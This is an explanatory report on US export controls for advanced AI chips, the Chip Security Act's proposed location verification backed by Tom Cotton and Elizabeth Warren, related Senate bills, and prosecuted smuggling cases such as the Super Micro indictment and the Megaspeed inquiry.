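# The Chip Security Act: Elizabeth Warren, Tom Cotton and the proposal to verify where exported AI chips are

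## What are the US rules on exporting AI chips?

In February 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill by the Republican senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas that would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Co-sponsoring a bill formally signals support but doesn't commit a senator to vote for it. The House of Representatives has its own version, called a companion bill, numbered H.R. 3447. Each chamber first sends a bill to a committee of members responsible for the subject, who can rewrite it, pass it on to the full chamber or never take it up. The bill becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto.

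The bill would add to existing US export controls, which forbid sending certain goods abroad or require a government licence to do so. The controls on AI chips are four years old and have changed direction several times, most recently on 19 November 2026.

### The chips

Advanced AI chips are processors used in data centres to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes data-centre chips from gaming hardware by their massive parallel processing, high memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can fetch data) and special features for AI work. Nvidia sells most of these chips, and AMD is its main American competitor. A large model needs thousands of chips working together, so the number of chips a country's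 companies can get limits what they can train and how many users they can serve.

The US government's stated concern is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of the controls, says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that advanced models could support, among other things, more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Chips are also easier to control than software or know-how, because they are physical objects and very few firms can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS. How much the controls achieve is disputed. CSIS thinks they can delay China's AI industry but not decisively block it, and points to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that built competitive models partly with chips bought before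 the ban and partly with smuggled ones.

### How a licence works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to keep a list of controlled goods and require licences to ship them. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, so the agency can tighten or loosen the controls immediately. Both of the main chip rules of 2026 took effect on the day they were published. Cotton's proposed requirement would be harder to undo because it would be written into statute.

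The Act covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. A US company that ships servers from California to a data centre in Malaysia is exporting them. If the Malaysian owner sends them on to Shenzhen, that is a re-export. If the owner hands them to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, or puts them to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. Each can need its own licence from BIS, even when no American takes part. US jurisdiction also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips.

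To get a licence, an exporter tells BIS what it wants to send, to whom and for what use, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The decision depends largely on the review policy BIS has announced for that type of sale. Officials weigh each application on its merits under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial they reject it unless the applicant can make an exceptional case.

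The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts goods by classification number. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) explains that 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 covers computers and other equipment containing them, with the letter "a" marking the most powerful group. Nvidia's H200 is a 3A090.a chip, and a server containing H200s falls under 4A090.a or a related entry. Cotton's bill uses the same two numbers to define the chips it applies to.

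The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800.

### From October 2022 to the H200 decision

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. A second round, which took effect on 17 November 2023, closed a loophole by requiring exporters to get a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were to be delivered elsewhere. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to stay within the American limits.

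In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with countries in tiers. Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Diffusion Rule had absorbed part of the 2023 requirement on Chinese companies abroad, so exporters began to ask whether that part had lapsed too. A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied. In June it added that the requirement covered equipment containing the chips. "Bona fide" data-centre operators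 who already had such chips could keep using them "until further notice", but BIS did not define "bona fide", as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted.

Policy on direct sales to China, by contrast, loosened. The administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 but let Nvidia resume selling the H20 three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for 25 per cent to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a January BIS statement that controlled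 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. Sales to military users remain prohibited. The buyer must screen its own customers so that no prohibited party rents the chips over the internet, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

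An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of every shipment on US soil before it leaves for China, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. Tang and Tran explain that the test is also meant to bring the chips into the United States on their way from Taiwan, so that the government can charge its 25 per cent as a tariff.

Most of these conditions protect American buyers or apply before the chips are exported. Only the conditions on customer screening and remote use apply afterwards, and for those BIS relies largely on the Chinese buyer's promises.

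### What has reached China

Chinese demand was enormous, judging by license applications. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

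BIS's tables, which date from 11 May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) pointed out. On 14 July Kessler told the same House committee that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes, citing a Reuters story, reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping them altogether by late November.

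Part of the explanation is that Beijing controls imports. Tang and Tran describe reports that the Chinese government was approving foreign chips selectively, in some cases only for companies that also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese ones. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), it let in a first limited number of H200s in August 2026, on condition that most of each company's allowance stay outside the mainland. That condition is hard to meet under the American rule, because BIS offers case-by-case review only for users located in China or Macau (Hong Kong counts as China). A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Indonesia, for example, still faces a presumption of denial.

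### The rules in December 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS brought in the latest change, an interim rule that mostly concerns third countries. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can often rent them by connecting to a data centre abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Morrison Foerster reports this threshold, which is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Services that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

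The same rule introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, where diversion means illegally moving an exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS seems to have done little of the drafting. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

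Neither the summary at the head of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes mentions a change to the January policy on sales to China. On that basis, as of early December 2026, no chip under 3A090 may go to China without a licence. BIS will consider an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States on 15 January 2026. The last condition excludes any new chip designed to fall just under the limits.

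| Sale | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X or a weaker controlled chip, from the United States to a user in China or Macau | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| A chip above either limit, such as Nvidia's leading Blackwell models, to China | Presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip re-exported to China from a third country, or transferred within China | Presumption of denial |
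| Any controlled chip exported to a Chinese company's site outside China | Presumption of denial |

Chips too weak to fall under 3A090 mostly need no licence, but the administration can still block their export, as it did with the H20 in April 2025.

### After the chip has left

These controls all apply at the time of sale, when BIS knows what the exporter has declared, who the buyer is and where the chips are supposed to go. After the chips ship, BIS relies on reports from exporters and buyers, tips, intelligence and occasional visits by officials to check that the chips are where they should be. In the January rule, BIS promises to confirm exporters' certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but it doesn't name a method that would show where a chip is.

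The problem is worst inside China. Buyers can redirect chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company, and Chinese state policy blurs the line between civilian and military work, so Tang and Tran expect the H200 conditions to be hard to audit. Third countries are more open to inspection, but they receive large volumes of chips, which have many owners. The November rule adds paperwork by requiring exporters and data centres to investigate their customers. But it still depends on what an exporter knows at the time of the sale, so careless exporters have little reason to look further.

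BIS also lacks the scale, tools and reach to follow chips through global supply chains, according to CSIS. CSIS would rather give it more investigators, officers posted to transit hubs such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and better data analysis than rely on the hardware. The agency's workload is growing too. BIS expected the January rule alone to add 100 licence applications a year, each with claims about supply, customers and security that someone must check.

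Cotton's bill is aimed at the period after delivery. If a server is shipped with the correct paperwork to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and is running in Shenzhen six months later, BIS has no routine way to tell unless someone reports the move or an inspector happens to visit.

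## Why did Elizabeth Warren join Tom Cotton's bill?

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on his own on 8 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (U.S. Senate, *S. 1705*, 2025). That committee handles export controls in the Senate, and Warren is its ranking member, meaning its senior member from the minority party. The bill had been before her committee for nine months when she signed on.

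### February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a vocal supporter of limits on chip sales to China, met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee and then Warren in private. Afterwards Warren told reporters that she and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, would introduce a bill banning the sale of certain AI chips to China. She also said she would join Cotton's bill on tracking chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*.

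The meeting probably did little to change Warren's mind. She had been working with Banks on chip exports since the previous September, and five days before Amodei's visit she had asked the Senate to condemn a sale of chips to the United Arab Emirates. The decision to sell H200s to China is the more likely trigger. BIS had put it into effect in January, and Axios gave it as the background to the new bills. On 11 February Warren publicised an answer she had obtained from Joshua Rudd, the general Trump had nominated to run the National Security Agency. Rudd agreed that China was seeking advanced AI chips to speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026).

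Warren formally became a co-sponsor on 12 February. The Congressional Record (2026), the official account of proceedings, notes in one sentence that Cotton asked for her name to be added. The same list of new co-sponsors also covers bills on robocalls, voter registration and Medicare. A press release with statements from both senators followed on 17 February.

### The reasons they gave

In that release, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*, Warren called the bill "a commonsense fix" for chip smuggling, "ensuring our export enforcement officials can stay one step ahead of smugglers". Cotton talked about markets, saying that with the new security measures the United States could "continue to expand access to U.S. technology without compromising our national security".

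When Warren joined the bill, Cotton repeated what he had said when he introduced it nine months earlier. *New Senate Bill Proposes Security Measures* (Smith, 2025) quoted the same sentences at the time. Cotton had wanted the bill to help American exports from the start.

Cotton explained how that is supposed to work in letters to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. In October 2025 he asked for help against smuggling through Malaysia and suggested that chips with anti-diversion features should get priority at customs. Less smuggling, he argued, would mean more American business in Southeast Asia (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, 2025). He wrote again in March 2026 with Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who leads the House version, after prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro. The two asked Lutnick to start on some of the bill's provisions without waiting for Congress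 (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). They conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but expected the checks to let companies sell "with greater peace of mind and open new markets" (text published by Capitol Releases).

If BIS can't tell whether a chip stays in Malaysia, it has to either refuse the sale or trust the buyer. A check after delivery would give it a reason to approve sales it might otherwise refuse, which is what Cotton wants. Warren can want the same check because limits on sales to China achieve less when smugglers can supply the chips BIS has refused to approve. The Chip Security Act doesn't itself ban or permit sales to any country, so the two senators can both support it without agreeing on how many chips America should sell, or to whom.

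They also disagree about the Trump administration. Cotton presents location checks as carrying out the president's policy, and his Malaysia letter quotes the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the Commerce Department to explore them. In her opening statement at a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026, Warren accused the department of clearing Nvidia's exports and said it had reportedly muzzled investigators. YubaNet's *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026) has the transcript. A legal requirement suits both senators because it would write the president's stated policy into law and bind a department that Warren doesn't trust to act on its own.

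Warren and Cotton's agreement is narrow. In the same statement, Warren promised to fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". She treated China as a separate issue, saying she had not met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to have US technology.

In November 2025, however, Cotton backed a resolution by the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons in favour of limiting AI chip sales to China, a measure Roll Call covered in *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). A year later he wrote on X that he had warned the administration "from the start" about China getting chips through smuggling and remote access, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. The two senators hold similar views on China. The harder cases are countries that are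 neither adversaries nor close allies, and the United Arab Emirates is the best example.

### The Emirates resolution

In May 2025 Trump announced a deal to let the United Arab Emirates buy several billion dollars' worth of advanced AI chips. Warren and three other Democrats, Chris Van Hollen, Andy Kim and Elissa Slotkin, responded in early 2026 with S. Res. 598, a resolution condemning the decision and calling on Trump to reverse it. Such a resolution states the Senate's opinion and has no legal force.

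Warren gave her reasons in a floor speech on 5 February, which the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026) reproduces. She said that some of the chips would go to G42, an Emirati AI company that American security officials have described as a possible conduit to China, and that American startups, universities and small businesses needed the chips. She also said that four days before Trump's inauguration, a member of Abu Dhabi's royal family had secretly agreed to pay half a billion dollars for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump denied knowing about that deal.

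Cotton's bill would address only part of this. A location check could show that a chip sold to G42 had moved from Abu Dhabi to China, but not that G42 had let a Chinese company use it over the internet. It also has no bearing on who invested in World Liberty Financial or whether American buyers should come first. Senators can support location checks whether they think the Emirates should have the chips under supervision or think the sale was corrupt. Slotkin, who introduced the resolution with Warren, co-sponsored Cotton's bill in June.

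### From the GAIN AI Act to the AI OVERWATCH Act

Warren's main attempt to limit chip sales to China began as a bill to give American buyers priority. In September 2025 Banks filed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, "for himself and Ms. Warren", as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Chipmakers would have had to fill outstanding American orders before selling to China or another country of concern, and they could not have offered foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Banks called it "simply an American first amendment". In the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren said small businesses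 and startups shouldn't have to wait behind China's technology giants.

The Senate passed the amendment in October 2025 in a package of additions described as uncontroversial. But Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, while Microsoft supported it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The White House also opposed it. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that it could weaken the American lead it was meant to protect. The House had left it out of its own defence bill, and in December the negotiators kept it out of the final one, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. Banks still held it against Huang a year later, saying at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had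 spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

On the day she met Amodei, Warren described her next bill with Banks as a "re-work" of GAIN and as a Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved in January. Banks introduced the new bill on 30 April 2026 with Warren, Cotton and three others as co-sponsors, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. 4456* (2026). The sponsors announced it on 4 May.

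Under the new bill, AI OVERWATCH, a sale to China would depend on how powerful the chip is and what the buyer will do with it, whereas under GAIN it depended mostly on whether an American customer was waiting for the chip. The bill would put the existing ban on selling the most capable chips to foreign adversaries into law. For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the user won't support an adversary's military, intelligence or surveillance work, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The department would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a licence, according to FDD Action's endorsement of the bill, *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

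Part of GAIN survives. A revised version in July would require Commerce to certify that exports won't undermine American supply, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). BIS's January condition about American orders is a weaker form of the same idea. The July revision also cut the ban on the most powerful chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), an article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks.

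Two examples show how AI OVERWATCH differs from the Chip Security Act. If Alibaba got a licence for H200s and installed them in the data centre named on its application, a location check would find every chip where it should be, and the Chip Security Act would give BIS no reason to object. AI OVERWATCH could stop that sale in advance, because Commerce would struggle to certify a buyer that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. But a location check could expose the move of the server shipped to Johor that ends up in Shenzhen. A further limit on licences adds little in that case, because the move is already illegal.

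Warren supports both bills, along with a third, the MATCH Act, which presses allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In December 2026, she summarized Cotton's bill, as quoted by Faisal, by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bill covers only the advanced chips under export control.

AI OVERWATCH also serves Cotton's aims, because it would speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies that meet security and ownership standards. Warren's support for the bill isn't necessarily at odds with her objection to the Emirates deal. The sponsors say the fast track would keep the technology under American ownership and oversight, whereas some of the chips in the Emirates deal were to go to an Emirati company.

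### The other co-sponsors

By November 2026 Cotton's bill had 21 co-sponsors (12 Republicans and nine Democrats), according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The most recent joined on 23 June.

| Period | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | Cynthia Lummis, Wyoming (4 June) | Maggie Hassan, New Hampshire (20 May); Brian Schatz, Hawaii (16 June) |
| September–December 2025 | Jim Banks, Indiana (11 September); Pete Ricketts, Nebraska (30 October); David McCormick, Pennsylvania (4 November); Josh Hawley, Missouri (17 December) | Chris Coons, Delaware (4 November) |
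| February–April 2026 | Kevin Cramer, North Dakota (26 February); John Kennedy, Louisiana (27 April) | Elizabeth Warren, Massachusetts (12 February); Catherine Cortez Masto, Nevada (13 April) |
| May–June 2026 | Thom Tillis, North Carolina (11 May); Tommy Tuberville, Alabama (14 May); Ashley Moody, Florida (17 June); Eric Schmitt, Missouri (18 June); Rick Scott, Florida (23 June) | Angela Alsobrooks, Maryland (21 May); Mark Kelly, Arizona (2 June); Elissa Slotkin, Michigan (2 June); Chuck Schumer, New York (15 June) |

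Warren was the ninth senator to sign and the fourth Democrat. The bill was already bipartisan, having gained support from both parties within a month of its introduction. Twelve senators joined in the four months after her, compared with eight in the nine months before, but it would be rash to credit her with the increase. Nine of the twelve signed between 11 May and 23 June, after the Super Micro charges and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's approval of its own version. Schumer's signature mattered because he leads the Senate's Democrats.

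### What her support was worth

Warren's seat on the Banking Committee gives her some power even in the minority. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department must hand over licensing information when the chairman or ranking member of the responsible committee asks for it. Warren used this power on 23 July 2026 to demand records from Kessler about a gap in the rules that might let foreign factories make advanced chips for unvetted middlemen, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). She also sits on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's defence bill. That became useful once the sponsors decided to attach the chip bills to the defence bill. The article that Banks's office reposted in July named Banks and Warren as the leaders of that effort.

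Her signature on Cotton's bill, by contrast, didn't oblige the committee to hold a vote, and PolicyRisk lists no roll-call vote on S. 1705. The chairman sets the agenda, and in February the chairman was Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican (no relation to Rick Scott, the co-sponsor from Florida). He first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Warren's signature also didn't bind her to later versions. She co-sponsored the text that Cotton introduced in May 2025, and the House has since rewritten its companion bill.

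Semafor reported that the White House still opposed all three chip bills in August 2026, even as conservative groups such as Heritage Action urged House leaders to pass them. But Warren's position has improved since Democrats won control of the Senate in November. She is expected to take over the Banking Committee in January 2027. *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* (Curi, 2026) noted that she would then control the committee's agenda and could pursue subpoenas. Cramer, who sits on the committee and signed Cotton's bill two weeks after she did, was already calling her "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" in November.

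## How do restricted chips reach China?

In the known smuggling cases, restricted chips went to China through middlemen. Typically, a broker takes an order from a Chinese customer, and a company elsewhere buys servers containing the chips as if for its own use. That company then sends them on to China without the required licence.

In an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave two reasons why chips are easy to divert. American companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them, so American law enforcement has fewer chances to notice a diversion or step in. Chip designers also often don't sell to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is another opportunity to divert it.

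### From the order to the unmarked box

The most detailed public description of a route comes from the Super Micro indictment, which federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment. One defendant has since pleaded guilty, but the charges against the others remain allegations.

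Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, worked with brokers who had customers in China. Prosecutors say the scheme began when the two men directed executives of a front company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro. Other fronts were much smaller, and some were in the United States. Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, allege that a firm called Janford Realtor bought processors bound for China although it had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

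Super Micro had to approve the order internally, so the defendants and Company-1's executives then allegedly prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user. BIS may have had even less information than Super Micro. In a Los Angeles case, shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore left the United States with papers that appeared valid, and prosecutors said exports to those countries didn't require licences at the time. If a sale needs no licence, no official reviews the buyer before the goods leave. The rule of 19 November 2026 changes this for five countries, though a forged end-user statement could still mislead whoever reads the application.

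Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, shipped to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and then sent to Company-1. The seller normally doesn't know where a chip goes after this delivery. The customer has paid, and the goods are where the documents say they should be. If Nvidia sold the chips to the server maker, it is one more sale removed from the customer. BIS doesn't automatically learn where the chips go next either. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that the agency require a notification whenever anyone re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership.

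Company-1 then hired a logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Smugglers can also disguise the goods before they leave America. Prosecutors in Houston allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't exist. In that case, the authorities could have lost track of the chips before the first export.

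The trade is fairly open inside China because selling chips that America restricts isn't a crime there, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026). In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. Deals vary widely in size. One case in Epoch AI's list involves a college student with six chips, while the *Financial Times* reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million worth in about three months of 2025.

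### Dummy servers at Super Micro's customer

Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of these replicas.

The Commerce Department was due to conduct its own inspection that December. On the eve of the visit, surveillance cameras at the warehouse recorded Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a Taiwanese broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", preparing dummy servers with another broker. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach others. Prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered inspectors' questions.

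Smugglers had used a similar trick before. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information. It found that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. An inspector who only compares serial numbers with a list will probably miss this, but turning the machines on would expose a dummy.

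The Justice Department's announcement leaves out what first led investigators to Company-1. BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, according to Epoch AI. Even so, at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, and the charges came ten months later.

In March, prosecutors charged Liaw, Chang and Sun with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods from the United States and to defraud the government. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five years each. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, as Freifeld reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. A judge will sentence him in September 2027.

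Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Super Micro's board, while Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant. In March it told CNN and other outlets that it had a robust compliance programme and was cooperating, and in August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

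Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on servers between 2024 and 2025, which is why news reports often describe this as a $2.5 billion smuggling case. Prosecutors value that spring's diversions at $510 million and say that most of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion in total.

Super Micro servers also feature in several other cases. By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Department of Justice (2026). In early October prosecutors accused a California man of sending $300 million of AI servers to China. In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips; 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. Such charges may not lead to convictions, and in one of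 the five American cases that EconoTimes reviewed, the court excluded key evidence.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, could turn out to be one of the largest smuggling cases so far or a matter of poor record-keeping. According to Public Trust Tracker, a website that follows allegations involving public officials, there were no public charges or court filings against the company as of 1 December 2026 (*Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026).

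The suspicion rests largely on a gap between the chips Megaspeed imported and those found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so are unaccounted for, though they might have been in storage or at a site outside the count. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them went to China. It also thinks that Megaspeed and Company-1 are different firms.

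The Justice and Commerce Departments gave their account of the case in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Nvidia told reporters in 2025 that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

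What happened between Nvidia and the investigators is disputed. The *New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff about the case in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The staff declined to meet and forwarded the emails. Hours later Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". The *Times* also reported that Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

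Stanciuc's account of the *Times* story, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026), links the two events in its headline, but their order alone doesn't show that the lawyer caused the halt. Agencies commonly step back when prosecutors open a criminal case. The joint statement doesn't address the emails, though, and Singapore's government says it got "limited information or assistance" after asking the Americans for help in September 2025. By November the affair had become a political scandal in Washington.

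The case shows how hard it is to establish where chips are, even after the authorities become suspicious. Commerce had begun investigating, Nvidia had counted chips and agents had visited in person, but nobody has publicly explained what happened to the 50,000 missing chips.

### DeepSeek, and chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company can have restricted chips without having smuggled them. DeepSeek is the best-known case in which possession and smuggling are confused. In April 2025 the House select committee on China concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that the company reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were then under export restrictions. Nvidia responded that it follows the government's instructions on what it can sell and where. DeepSeek reported in its V3 paper that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China and could sell there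 until the controls of late 2023.

The committee's wording covers both smuggled chips and chips that were bought legally before they were restricted, such as H800s bought in early 2023 and H20s bought before April 2025. Chips count as smuggled only if they were already under export controls when they entered China without a licence. CSIS believes that DeepSeek had some smuggled chips, but it isn't possible to work out how many from the total in the committee's report.

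Chips that a Chinese firm rents in a data centre abroad stay outside China, so renting them isn't diversion unless someone moves them or transfers them illegally. Until last month, such renting was generally lawful if the customer wasn't on a sanctions list and the work wasn't for a prohibited purpose, such as certain military uses.

A data centre in Malaysia that rents 500 H200s to a Chinese company stays below the November rule's threshold, which is equivalent to about 760 H200s. If it rents the company 1,000, an exporter that knows about the rental needs a licence to supply the data centre. Shipping even one H200 to Shenzhen requires a licence.

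To enforce the rental limit, officials need to know who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. Knowing where the chips are doesn't help much. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires customer checks that cover indirect Chinese ownership, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

### How many chips?

Nobody has a direct count of the chips smuggled into China. In the October interview, CSET cited an estimate of over 450,000 advanced AI chips in 2024 and 2025. The source is most likely Epoch AI's April 2026 report, which gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips for those two years and a range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk gave a closer figure, 452,000, but it is in H100-equivalents, while CSET was counting chips.

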